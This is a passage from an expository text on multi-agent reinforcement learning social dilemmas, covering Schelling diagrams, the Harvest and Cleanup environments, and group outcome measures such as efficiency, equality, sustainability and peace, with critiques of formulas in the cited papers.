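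| **Don't clean, D(x)** | 0 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

A farmer's own choice doesn't change x, so she compares the two numbers in a column. If D were higher in every column, defecting would be dominant, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Here a farmer does better to clean if nobody else does, but to leave the work to the others if anybody else cleans, so the dilemma involves greed without fear, as in Chicken.

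To find the equilibria, suppose k farmers clean. Each cleaner sees k − 1 others cleaning, while each of the rest sees k. Nobody gains by switching if C(k − 1) is at least D(k − 1) and D(k) is at least C(k). Only k = 1 meets both conditions, so in equilibrium one farmer cleans and gets 2, while the other four get 6 each.

The slopes show the externalities, meaning the effects of one player's choice on the others. Both curves rise, so every extra cleaner helps all the other farmers. The curves can also slope in opposite directions. If cooperating means taking a second road to relieve the main one, each driver who cooperates helps those on the main road but adds to the traffic on the second. D then rises with x while C falls.

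The group's total payoff with k cleaners is

k × C(k − 1) + (5 − k) × D(k)

which comes to 0, 26, 37, 43, 44 and 42.5 for zero to five cleaners. The optimum is four. A fifth cleaner would raise each farmer's benefit by 0.5, or 2.5 in total, at a cost of 4. It is easy to go wrong here by taking both payoffs from the same column, although cleaners and non-cleaners in one group see different numbers of others cleaning. *The Schelling Diagram* (1987) argues that Schelling's own presentation leaves it unclear which of two similar-looking diagrams he means, and that confusing them leads to misreadings.

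When a group does best with only some members cooperating, it has to decide who gets to rest. Schelling suggests holding a lottery, taking turns, or having those who rest compensate those who work. If the farmers take turns, each averages 8.8, slightly more than the 8.5 each would get if all five always cleaned.

The games from earlier sections take the same form, with C(0) = S, C(1) = R, D(0) = P and D(1) = T:

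| Game | C(0), C(1) | D(0), D(1) | How the curves lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 3 | 1, 4 | D above C throughout |
| Chicken | 1, 3 | 0, 4 | C starts above D and ends below it |
| Stag Hunt | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | C starts below D and ends above it |

Where the D curve is higher than the C curve, players have a reason to stop cooperating, and where it is lower, they have a reason to start. These incentives move the group towards a mix of cooperators and defectors in Chicken, and towards either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting in the Stag Hunt.

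### How group size changes the game

A climate game in Barfuss (2025), *Strategic Interactions*, a set of lecture notes, becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only when enough players take part. Everyone who cuts emissions brings each player, themselves included, €100 in avoided damage, and pays €250. The curves are

D(x) = 100x and C(x) = 100(x + 1) − 250

so D is always €150 higher. Two players face no dilemma, because even if both cut emissions, each gets €200 for a cost of €250. With three or more players, universal cooperation beats universal defection, and the dilemma appears.

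Schelling also asks how many players must cooperate to do better than if nobody cooperated, even when everyone else defects. In the climate game the answer is three. In a group of five, the three cooperators each gain €50, while the other two each gain €300 without paying anything. Members of a coalition can therefore be better off than they would be with no coalition, even though each would do better still by leaving while the others stayed.

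Barfuss then adds a threshold, so that everyone loses €350 unless all players cut emissions. In a five-player game, if the other four cut emissions, a player now gets €250 by cutting too and €50 by not cutting. If fewer of the others cut, defecting still pays more (D remains above C), so the game has become a Stag Hunt.

Adding players can have the same effect as a threshold. Suppose D(x) = x and C(x) = 2x − 3. In a group of three, D is higher at every x, but each player gets 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a group of six, a player gets 7 by cooperating and 5 by defecting when the other five cooperate, so no one gains by defecting once everyone cooperates. For this reason, Schelling did not give the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma any special status. He thought it mattered more whether a better outcome lasts once people reach it or needs enforcement.

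### The definition for groups

Hughes and colleagues keep the two sets of policies from the 2017 definition and restate the payoff conditions for N players. In terms of the two curves, the conditions are:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear) or when x is large (greed), or both.

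The channel game qualifies, since 8.5 is more than both 0 and 2, and D(4) exceeds C(4).

The published version contains an indexing slip. It writes R_c(ℓ) for the average payoff of cooperators in a group with ℓ cooperators in total, so C(x) corresponds to R_c(x + 1). But the second condition uses R_c(0), the payoff of cooperators when there are none. The conditions for fear and greed compare R_d(i) with R_c(i), which are the payoffs of a defector and a cooperator in the same group rather than the payoffs of one player's two options. Taken literally, these conditions imply that the channel game involves fear, because the lone cleaner gets 2 and her neighbours get 6. Yet she has no reason to stop cleaning, since she would then get 0. The verbal descriptions next to the formulas make the intended meaning clear.

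Hughes and colleagues call their definition consistent with the two-player one, but they leave out the condition 2R > T + S. A game in which players do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating can therefore meet the 2018 definition but not the 2017 one. The looser definition suits groups because a real conflict of interest can remain when the best outcome leaves somebody out, as in the channel game.

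### Dilemmas between now and later

A Schelling diagram usually shows returns over a whole episode, so it doesn't show when the gains and losses arrive. Hughes and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice in the short term. More exactly, given a starting state and any policies for the other players, the policy that maximizes a player's return over the next k steps is a defecting one for every sufficiently small k.

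The well from the beginning is an example. On the first day, dipping twice brings up two buckets and dipping once brings up one, whatever the neighbour does, so D is a flat line at 2 and C is a flat line at 1. Both neighbours do best by drawing heavily, so there is no dilemma yet. Without discounting, the total from mutual restraint equals the total from mutual heavy use after three days and exceeds it from the fourth. Over ten days, C yields 5.5 buckets if the neighbour draws heavily and 10 if the neighbour shows restraint, while D yields 6.5 and 11, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

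Gathering, by contrast, can be a sequential social dilemma without being an intertemporal one, if shooting counts as defection. In the made-up version, a player who decides to shoot collects nothing for eight steps while aiming, so collecting peacefully earns more over eight steps or fewer. This fits the finding that more patient agents shot more.

The definition needs care with starting states. In Cleanup, one of the two games Hughes and colleagues introduce the definition for, players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Each episode begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so for the first few steps every policy earns nothing, and defecting is no better than cooperating. The definition works if "best" includes ties, or if play starts from a cleaner river.

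### What the curves hide

In equilibrium, exactly one farmer cleans the channel, but the game has five equilibria because any of the five farmers could be the one who cleans. Each would prefer that someone else did it, and the diagram doesn't show how they would decide who does.

Differences between players can settle who cleans. Suppose cleaning costs one farmer 2.5 instead of 4. She gains by joining a neighbour who is cleaning alone, because a second cleaner adds 3 to her benefit. The neighbour, whose cost is still 4, then does better to stop. In the only equilibrium where nobody randomises, she cleans alone. A diagram of average payoffs would still show one cleaner, but not that it is always the same one.

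Schelling dealt with unequal players by drawing another curve. For each number of people who cooperate, the curve shows how many would then want to cooperate. The group is in equilibrium where the two numbers are equal. The curve shows which choice people prefer but not by how much, so it can't show which outcome is best for the group.

The two curves also leave out players who sometimes cooperate and sometimes don't. If all five farmers have the same costs, there is an equilibrium in which each independently cleans on about 20% of days. Nobody cleans on roughly a third of days, and each farmer averages about 4.2, compared with 5.2 when one farmer reliably does the work. Conditional policies are a bigger problem, because a group of players who cooperate only as long as the others do has no fixed x. The number of cooperators depends on how play unfolds. Barfuss also notes that the model treats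 people as anonymous, whereas users of a local commons often know one another, talk and return favours.

The curves also don't determine whether a group reaches its equilibrium. Suppose nobody is cleaning the channel, and every morning all five farmers do whatever would have been best the day before. All five clean on the first morning. Each sees the other four cleaning and stops, so nobody cleans the next day, and the cycle repeats. Bischi and Merlone (2009), in *Global Dynamics in Binary Choice Models with Social Influence*, added an explicit adjustment rule to Schelling's games to study such oscillations, which his analysis had not considered.

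### Estimating the curves

When players have to learn their policies, researchers estimate C and D from play, just as they estimate the empirical payoff matrix. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) extended this kind of analysis to many players in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. With five players, researchers need only six kinds of group, with zero to five cooperators. A group with three cooperators, for example, gives both C(2) and D(3).

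The hard part is producing policies that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues altered the environment so that some agents had no choice:

- In Harvest, where apples grow back faster if there are more apples nearby, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few remained.
- In Cleanup, they created defectors by taking away some agents' ability to clean. They gave the other agents a small reward for the group's success to encourage them to clean.

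This avoids having to choose a cut-off on a scale of aggressiveness, and it guarantees that a defector in Cleanup doesn't contribute. But a cooperator, though able to clean, may still do so badly or seldom. In Harvest, a cooperator that can't pick apples in sparse areas also can't take the last apples before a defector does. A cooperator without this restriction might do so and earn more than the estimated C(0).

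Hughes and colleagues say that the resulting diagrams "prove" their environments are social dilemmas. The diagrams support this claim for the policies tested, which is all the definition requires. But they can't show that a player free to choose any policy would face the same temptations.

### Nine environments in SocialJax

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used rewards rather than restrictions to produce cooperators and defectors in *SocialJax*, a software suite of nine social dilemma environments. They adapted the environments mainly from an earlier suite, Melting Pot, and rewrote them to train agents at least 50 times faster. They trained cooperators with a reward shared by all agents, and defectors with each agent receiving only its own reward. They then mixed the two in different proportions and averaged the returns over 30 episodes. They repeat the 2018 definition, including the mistake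 in its index.

They also sorted the environments into classic types of dilemma by design. The measured curves often disagree with those labels:

| Environment | What cooperators do | Main motive in the curves | Label by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | take their own colour | fear | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Mushrooms | eat mushrooms that reward only others | fear | Chicken |
| Gift Refinement | give away tokens, which triples them | fear | Stag Hunt |
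| Harvest (three maps) | leave apples to regrow | fear | tragedy of the commons |
| Clean Up | clean the river | greed | tragedy of the commons |
| Coop Mining | mine gold together | greed | Stag Hunt |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | collect "cooperate" tokens | greed | Prisoner's Dilemma |

In the environments with fear, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. By these measurements, these environments are closer to Stag Hunts than to Prisoner's Dilemmas.

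The missing greed in SocialJax's result for Coins probably reflects the particular defectors that Guo and colleagues trained rather than the game itself. The payoffs are the usual ones, so a player could earn more than a cooperator by copying its policy and also picking up any other coins directly in its path. Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish agents did earn more than prosocial ones against a prosocial partner.

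Those defectors learned among other selfish agents and had no chance to practise exploiting a cooperative group. The same problem may affect Harvest. On the open map, a single defector caused severe losses by taking the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grew back. An agent that trained among cooperators might learn to take a little more than they do without destroying the patch. Greed could then appear in Harvest as well. Researchers could test this by freezing the cooperators' policies and training one newcomer on its own reward.

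In Coop Mining, the cooperators' habits can also shape the curves. Any agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, while mining gold takes two to four agents and gives each of them 8. Guo and colleagues attribute the greed to cooperators ignoring the iron, which leaves more for a defector. If cooperators also mined iron on their way to the gold, they would reduce the defector's advantage without any change to the rules.

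In Clean Up, the trained cooperators may not have been very good at cooperating. In a separate study, Guo and colleagues trained agents that shared only part of their rewards. The group's return averaged 1,780 when each agent valued a point for another agent half as much as a point for itself, but 970 with a fully common reward. The researchers suggest that under a common reward, agents struggle to tell which of their actions helped, and they can benefit without contributing. The cooperators in the diagram were also trained with a common reward, so the estimated C is probably too low, at least when most of the group cooperates.

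The curves for Clean Up show a threshold as well as greed, because apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents clean. A lone cleaner therefore gains nothing, but the third agent to clean may gain a good deal. Schelling described the same pattern in committee meetings, where attending is pointless if there won't be a quorum, worthwhile if it completes one, and unnecessary if enough others are going. Such a game can have one equilibrium in which nobody cleans and another in which just enough agents do. Agents trained only on their own rewards ended up with an average return of zero.

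## Harvest: depleting a commons, and how group outcomes are measured

In Harvest, players collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back where none remain. The game models a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. Perolat and colleagues built the first version in 2017 and called it the commons game. They also proposed four measures of how a group fares, which researchers still use.

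### How the apples grow back

An apple is worth 1 point, and the map resets after an episode of 1,000 steps. At every step, each empty spot where an apple can grow has some chance of producing one. The chance depends on how many apples stand within two squares. Hughes and colleagues changed the numbers in their 2018 version, which they call Harvest:

| Apples within two squares | Chance per step, 2017 | Chance per step, 2018 |
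|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Take a patch of five spots in the shape of a plus sign, far from any other apples. Every spot is within two squares of the other four, counting along rows and columns. With the 2017 numbers, and players who eat each new apple as it appears, the patch produces:

| Apples left standing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
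|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apples per 100 steps | 5 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The best policy is to leave three apples unpicked, which yields about 100 apples in an episode. Picking every apple in the patch yields five, after which no more grow.

A player who eats one of the last three apples gains a point now. If the patch then stays at two apples, it produces 0.07 fewer apples per step. At the agents' discount factor of 0.99, that loss is worth about seven apples today. A player who has the patch to itself bears the whole loss and should leave the apple alone, but one who shares the patch equally with eleven others bears only a twelfth of it, about 0.6 of an apple, and does better to eat.

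Perolat and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. Users keep taking from a resource as long as their share of the damage is smaller than their gain, and one user who holds back can't save it alone. They also found that a lone agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, following a route close to the best possible one.

Players can also fire a "time-out beam" like the one in Gathering, but here a single hit is enough to remove a player, and the removal lasts 25 steps. In earlier laboratory commons experiments, people could pay to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues consider the time-out more realistic because it works through events in the game instead of changing the scores.

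The 2018 version went back to fines. When a shot hits, the target loses 50 points and the shooter loses 1, while a miss has no penalty. The target stays on the map, so players can punish each other but can't reduce the number of harvesters.

### Four measures of how a group fares

A single agent's return is a poor guide to what is happening in the orchard. Perolat and colleagues therefore track four quantities. With N players, an episode of T steps and a return of Rᵢ for player i, they are:

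- **Efficiency**: the group's total reward, U = ΣRᵢ / T.
- **Equality**: one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so that E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ).
- **Sustainability**: the average time at which players collect reward, S = (1/N) Σtᵢ, where tᵢ is the mean step at which player i eats an apple.
- **Peace**: the average number of players on the map, P = N − (total steps that players spend in time-out) / T.

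U, S and P are averages over episodes. To illustrate the equality formula, suppose five players earn 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60. Each of the four poorer players differs from the richest by 50, and the double sum counts each such pair twice, which gives 400. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000, so the Gini coefficient is 0.4 and equality is 0.6.

The efficiency of the same group depends on the convention used. Perolat and colleagues describe it in words as an average over players, which would be 20, but their formula divides the total by the number of steps, which gives 0.1 in a 1,000-step episode. Others report the total, 100. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between groups of the same size over the same number of steps, but it can make figures from two papers look very different.

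In a 1,000-step episode, players who eat at a steady rate throughout have a sustainability of about 500, and the figure is lower if the orchard dies early. If twelve players each spend 300 steps in time-out, peace (P) is 12 × 0.7 = 8.4.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Perolat and colleagues followed the four measures through training and found three phases.

The first phase, naivety, lasts for about 900 episodes. Agents start by wandering at random and eating any apples they step on. Because they pick apples poorly, the orchard stays full, and efficiency is close to the highest level it ever reaches. Tagging brings no benefit while apples are everywhere, so agents stop doing it and peace rises. Sustainability slips as agents learn to head for the areas where apples are densest.

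The next phase, tragedy, begins around episode 900, when agents start picking too fast for the apples to grow back and sustainability drops sharply. At the worst point, the orchard is bare about halfway through an episode. Although each agent has become better at picking, together they collect less than half as many apples as they did when they moved at random.

The third phase, maturity, starts at about episode 1,500. Agents learn that when apples are scarce, removing a rival by tagging it leaves more for themselves. They later tag one another even when apples are more plentiful. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recover to slightly above their original levels.

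Efficiency can rise as peace falls because a player in time-out can't pick apples. Suppose an orchard has 20 plus-shaped patches that together can supply at most two apples per step, and each player can pick one apple every five steps. Twelve players can pick 2.4 apples per step, so they wear the patches down until nothing grows. If time-outs keep the average number of players on the map at 8.4, the group picks about 1.7 apples per step and the orchard survives, even though no player has shown any restraint.

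Perolat and colleagues support this explanation with a run in which agents couldn't tag each other. Final sustainability was considerably lower, and agents often depleted the apples before the episode ended. Tagging therefore affects sustainability, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from having fewer pickers, because disabling the beam also stops agents from using it to defend an area.

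Researchers have since described the third phase in different ways. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors, and explicitly not to voluntary restraint. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes agents that adopt strategies balancing immediate reward against preserving the commons. The run without the beam favours Wu's account, since agents that had learned to limit their own harvesting would not have needed to shoot.

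*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports that selfish agents in Harvest did well early in training, then depleted the apples sooner as they got better at collecting them. Groups that included agents trained to imitate their partners' social behaviour also went through a tragedy of the commons, but later reached higher returns and better sustainability.

Wu gave agents reputations. Each agent formed opinions of the others it saw, shared them with nearby agents, and received a reward that depended partly on its own reputation. When opinions spread this way, agents earned more from apples and were more peaceful, so a group can raise efficiency without giving up peace. But a fixed rule, rather than the agents, decided which acts counted as antisocial.

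### Territories and walls

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam. This agent drove the others out of a small part of the map. It generally kept the apple stock there healthy and collected more than any of the others, who roamed the rest of the map and usually stripped it of apples.

The only agent that could tag others had the incentives of a sole owner. An apple it left unpicked would still be there later, so it would have borne the whole seven-apple loss in the patch example. It both excluded others and harvested with restraint, which shows that the two are compatible. However, the researchers had created this owner by removing the other agents' ability to tag.

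In the next experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the map varied instead. Three maps had the same arrangement of apples. In the first, walls enclosed four regions with one entrance each. In the second, the regions had two additional entrances, and the third had no walls. A fourth map had one entrance per region, and apples in one of the regions were denser and grew faster.

Equality was lower where agents could more easily keep others out. If four of the twelve agents each held one region and collected equal amounts, and the other eight collected nothing, equality would be 4/12, or 0.33.

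Perolat and colleagues tested whether the same agent kept earning the most by identifying the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes on each map and tracking its reward. On the single-entrance map with equal regions, walls made a monopoly possible, but the early leader eventually lost its advantage. On the map with one rich region, the other agents never caught up with the early leader. On the other two maps, being early brought no such advantage.

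### When it pays to tag

Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for the choice between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. After 500 episodes, each additional player who gives up tagging lowers the returns of all the others, whether they tag or not, as expected if tagging mainly keeps harvesters off the map.

After 3,000 episodes, a player gets a higher return by tagging, whatever the other players do. The only equilibrium is for everyone to tag, but the group's average return is highest when seven players don't. Beyond five non-taggers, each additional one raises the remaining taggers' returns but lowers those of the other non-taggers. This is probably because the non-taggers, who are unarmed, crowd the unprotected parts of the map while the taggers keep their own areas productive.

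The group gets its best result when seven players don't tag, even though they get less than the players who do. Any of the seven would gain by starting to tag, but the average return would then fall.

The early diagram doesn't fit a social dilemma in which tagging is defection and not tagging is cooperation. In a social dilemma, a cooperator should do better among cooperators than among defectors. After 500 episodes, a non-tagger does worse among other non-taggers than among taggers, so the second condition of the definition fails. The conflict in Harvest is over how much to pick, and tagging partly relieves it. Hughes and colleagues tested that conflict more directly by creating cooperators that couldn't pick where few apples remained.

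### Equality with monopolists and fines

When one player takes everything, the Gini coefficient is (N − 1)/N, so equality is 1/N, which is 0.2 in a group of five and about 0.08 in a group of twelve. If k players share everything equally and the others get nothing, equality is k/N. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a value of 0 as one agent monopolising all rewards, but the formula can't produce 0 when returns are non-negative.

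The Gini coefficient's upper limit matters when reading results from small groups. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) reports a coefficient near 0.8 among seven agents trained to maximise the group's total in Cleanup. The highest possible value for seven agents is 0.86, so the outcome was nearly as unequal as it could be. Multiplying the coefficient by N/(N − 1) would make groups of different sizes easier to compare.

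Fines cause more serious trouble. Say that five players have eaten 40 apples each, and the others then repeatedly fine one of them. Leaving out the single point that each fine costs the shooter, the formula gives:

| Fines on one player | That player's return | Group total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −110 | 50 | −1.4 |
| 4 | −160 | 0 | undefined |
| 5 | −210 | −50 | 5 |

The equality formula divides by the group's total return. The fifth fine turns that total from positive to negative, so equality appears to jump from far below 0 to far above 1, even though the group has only become more unequal. The 2018 version of Harvest has fines of this size. Hughes and colleagues give the same equality formula, but their main Harvest results cover collective return, apples eaten and sustainability instead.

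Economists had already encountered this problem. *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game* explains that the Gini index works only if everyone's wealth has the same sign, and uses a modified index for mixed groups. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) solves the problem by dividing by the sum of absolute returns, and replaces N with N − 1 so that a monopoly scores 1. On this scale, inequality in the three cases above is 0.56, 0.63 and 0.68, rising with each fine as it should. The study also reports the share of players with negative totals, which is one in five in all three cases.

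Equality also depends on the period over which returns are added up. If the five players who earned 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 took turns earning the 60, equality would be 0.6 in every episode. Over five episodes, each would earn 100, and equality would be 1. Averaging equality over single episodes would give 0.6 whether the players took turns or the same player always earned the most, which is why Perolat and colleagues' check on the early leaders was necessary.

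### Late eating and quiet maps

Sustainability measures when players eat apples, not how many apples are left. A group that waits for 900 steps and then strips the orchard at a steady rate has a sustainability of about 950, nearly twice that of a group that harvests steadily and leaves the trees full. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes the measure as showing how evenly rewards are spread over time, but perfectly even rewards would give a value of around 500, and a higher value would mean they were less even. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* makes this reference point explicit by dividing by the episode length, so that uniform collection scores 0.5.

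A group can harvest steadily and still collect few apples. In the plus-shaped patch, sustainability is about 500 whether players keep two apples standing or three, but the group collects about 30 apples per episode in the first case and about 100 in the second. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) makes the same point about a renewable resource that is less productive to harvest when the stock is low. Players there need to keep the stock high to get high returns, not just avoid depleting it.

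The sustainability formula counts every player equally, no matter how many apples each one eats. Suppose eleven agents eat five apples each in the first 50 steps, while a twelfth guards its own patch and eats 100 apples spread over the episode. The eleven have a mean time of about 25 and the twelfth has one of 500, so sustainability is 65. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* averages over apples instead, which gives 331. Both averages are valid, but averaging over players gives most of the weight to the eleven agents with nothing left to eat, while averaging over apples gives most of it to the agent with its own patch.

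Peace has a similar problem. It counts the players on the map, so it is high when nobody shoots and also when everybody avoids a single dangerous shooter. In the experiment with one armed agent, peace could not have fallen far, because only one of the twelve agents could shoot. Yet the unarmed agents had lost the best part of the orchard. Counting how many hits each player made would be more informative, and *Fairness over Equality* reports this alongside peace.

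Papers also differ in how they measure peace. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) expresses it as a number of players, while *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* defines it as a proportion of time steps. For a group of twelve, 8.4 on the first scale would be 0.7 on the second. In the version with fines, no one leaves the map, so neither scale is useful, and Hughes and colleagues dropped the measure.

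### Who pays for a high total

Efficiency takes no account of who receives the apples. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, show how much this can hide. They trained seven agents in a version of Harvest with the 50-point fine, and reported each group's total return, the return of its poorest agent and its Nash welfare. Nash welfare is a geometric mean, which they compute as

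exp( (1/N) Σ log(1 + Rᵢ) ) − 1

with negative returns counted as 0. For the group that earned 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, it is about 14.5, compared with an ordinary average of 20. A total that goes mostly to one agent produces little Nash welfare.

Four of their groups, each averaged over eight training runs, compare as follows:

| What the agents learn from | Total | Poorest agent | Nash welfare | Mean step of eating |
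|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 211 | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| Own reward plus the others' actual rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 6 | 195 |
| Own reward, with credit for the others' estimated gains | 416 | 8.5 | 36 | 195 |
| Own reward on a different scale | 302 | 31 | 42 | 108 |

Agents that cared about the others' rewards tripled the group's total, but most of the extra apples went to one agent, and the poorest ended with almost nothing. Wu mentions a similar result from earlier work on Harvest, in which altruistic agents raised the total but made rewards less equal because they in effect subsidised their selfish peers.

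The first row shows the opposite fault. An equal share of 211 is 30, which matches the group's Nash welfare, so its members shared almost equally. They ate their apples at step 46 on average. Their shares were so equal because every agent had helped empty the orchard and none had much afterwards.

High Nash welfare also doesn't prove that agents cooperated. The fourth group scored highest on it, and its poorest agent did better than the poorest agent in any other group, although its agents took no account of one another. Mohamed and colleagues included this group as a control, to separate the effect of caring about others from the effect of changing the size of the reward. Because of this result, they don't treat welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

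Fines make totals even harder to interpret. Another of their groups, whose agents disliked any gap between their own rewards and those of the others, had an average total of −1,935. Only fines can push returns that low, so these agents must have been shooting at one another. The uncertainty was about 4,600 points either way, which suggests that a few disastrous runs account for much of the average. The group's Nash welfare was 0.2, about the same as if it had earned nothing, because large negative returns and zero returns count the same in the formula.

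Hughes and colleagues dealt with the same problem by plotting apples eaten separately from collective return. In their Harvest, a single agent that disliked falling behind could fine the others often enough for the group of five to harvest sustainably. The group ate many more apples but lost much of the gain to fines, since each fine destroys 51 points. The collective return includes this loss, so counting only apples would overstate the benefit of the policing.

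### Measures of restraint and survival

Some later versions of the game make restraint easier to observe. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches and each apple contributes to the regrowth of every other apple in its patch. The last apple in a patch is called "endangered". A group that never eats endangered apples can keep harvesting indefinitely, so an observer can judge an agent's restraint by whether it eats them, regardless of its score.

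The Commons Harvest map in Melting Pot has a similar layout. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes it as four large and two small patches shared by seven agents. A patch can recover fully, given enough time, as long as one apple is left, but regrowth from that minimum is slow. In the plus-shaped patch, one apple takes about 25 steps to become two, and two take another 33 to become three.

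Studies of language models that share a resource often measure how long it lasts. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) defines survival time as the number of steps until the stock falls to a threshold or the first agent starves. It defines efficiency as the harvest divided by the largest sustainable harvest, averaged over time. A ratio above 1 in any round means the agents are overharvesting.

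The average over time can mislead, because a group that takes twice the sustainable harvest for half the game and nothing afterwards scores 1, the same as a group that takes the sustainable harvest throughout. Survival time shows the collapse, but a group that barely harvests can survive to the end and earn very little. The two measures are therefore much more informative together.

In OpenHarvest, a Harvest variant with hidden growth rules, a trial ends early if no apples remain. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of language models on it in *OpenSocialJax*, and every team eventually exhausted the orchard. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies commons games where some players have more power than others. It also reports survival, along with the rate at which leaders extract the resource.

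Papers on learning agents in 2026 mostly choose from the 2017 set, and few use all of it. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares groups by apples eaten and the Gini index, leaving other measures to an appendix. The choices in five recent papers are:

| Paper | How much | Who gets it | When, or how long | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | total reward | equality | sustainability | peace |
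| *Fairness over Equality* | average return | results by type of agent | sustainability | peace, number of hits |
| *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* | apples eaten | Gini index | not in the main results | not in the main results |
| *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | total payoff, efficiency | equality | survival rate and time | leaders' extraction |
| Mohamed and colleagues | total return | Nash welfare, poorest agent | mean step of eating | none |

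The number of apples eaten and the Gini index are enough to show that one method produces more than another or shares more evenly, but not whether a group ate less because it depleted the orchard or because it picked too cautiously. These problems need opposite remedies. Reporting the number of unpicked apples at each step would show which one occurred. It would also distinguish groups that the sustainability measure fails to tell apart, and a simulation already has to track this number to decide where the next apple grows.

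## Cleanup: who does the work that everyone needs

In Harvest, players help the group by leaving apples unpicked. In Cleanup, the other game that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Anyone can then eat the apples, so each player would rather let someone else do the cleaning.

### The river and the orchard

Five players collect apples from a field and get 1 point per apple. A separate river waters the field. At every step there is a 50% chance that a new cell of waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. At that level the river is saturated and no apples grow. Every episode starts with a saturated river, so nobody can score until someone cleans it.

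Each player has two beams. One imposes the same fine as in Harvest. The other removes waste, and firing it doesn't reduce the player's reward. But its range is short, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* points out, so a player has to walk away from the apples to use it and loses time it could have spent eating.

The published rules contain a mistake. Hughes and colleagues write in the main text that waste lowers the apple growth rate linearly until growth stops. But their supplement gives the probability of growth as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river, so apples would grow fastest when the river is dirtiest. Replacing x with 1 − x makes the formula match the text, giving 0.125 for a spotless river and 0 for a saturated one.

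A later version of the game, in *SocialJax*, has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues set the probability of growth to

α × (dirt − θ_d) / (θ_r − θ_d)

and keep the fraction between 0 and 1. Here dirt is the polluted share of the river, and α is the fastest growth rate. With θ_d = 0.4 and θ_r = 0, a river that is 20% polluted gives half the fastest rate, as it should. But they describe θ_d as the lower end of the pollution range and θ_r as the upper end, and with the thresholds that way round, dirt would again help the apples.

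Below saturation, waste arrives at the same rate however dirty the river is, so to hold the waste at any such level, the group must clear an average of one cell every two steps. Suppose a full-time cleaner clears 0.3 cells per step. One cleaner can't keep up, and the river stays close to saturation. Two cleaners clear 0.6, so the river gets steadily cleaner. If each cleaner clears only 0.2 cells per step, the group needs three. This would explain the threshold in *SocialJax*, where apples grew only if at least three of the seven agents cleaned.

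### Providing a good and sparing one

Hughes and colleagues use an older division of social dilemmas into two kinds. In a public goods dilemma, such as Cleanup, a person gives something up to provide something that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, such as Harvest, a person is tempted to take a benefit that depletes something everyone shares.

An agent that does nothing is cooperating in Harvest but free riding in Cleanup. Cooperating in Cleanup takes skill, because the agent has to find the river, aim at the waste and return often enough to keep the waste from building up. It also takes coordination, because the group needs enough cleaners but collects fewer apples if too many members are at the river.

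Another difference is that a stripped patch in Harvest never recovers, whereas players in Cleanup can restart apple growth at any time by cleaning the river. But an agent in Harvest can guard a patch and eat the apples it saves. A cleaner can't guard the orchard while it is at the river, so the apples go to whoever is in the orchard.

### Why cleaning is hard to learn

Suppose the river has 100 cells, so it saturates at 40 cells of waste, and two agents have cleaned it completely. One of them then leaves for the orchard, and waste builds up by 0.2 cells per step. Apples still grow at three quarters of the full rate after 50 steps, and growth stops after 200. If the agent that left eats one apple every five steps, it has eaten about 40 by the time growth stops. At a discount factor of 0.99, an apple lost 200 steps from now counts for only 0.13 of an apple today.

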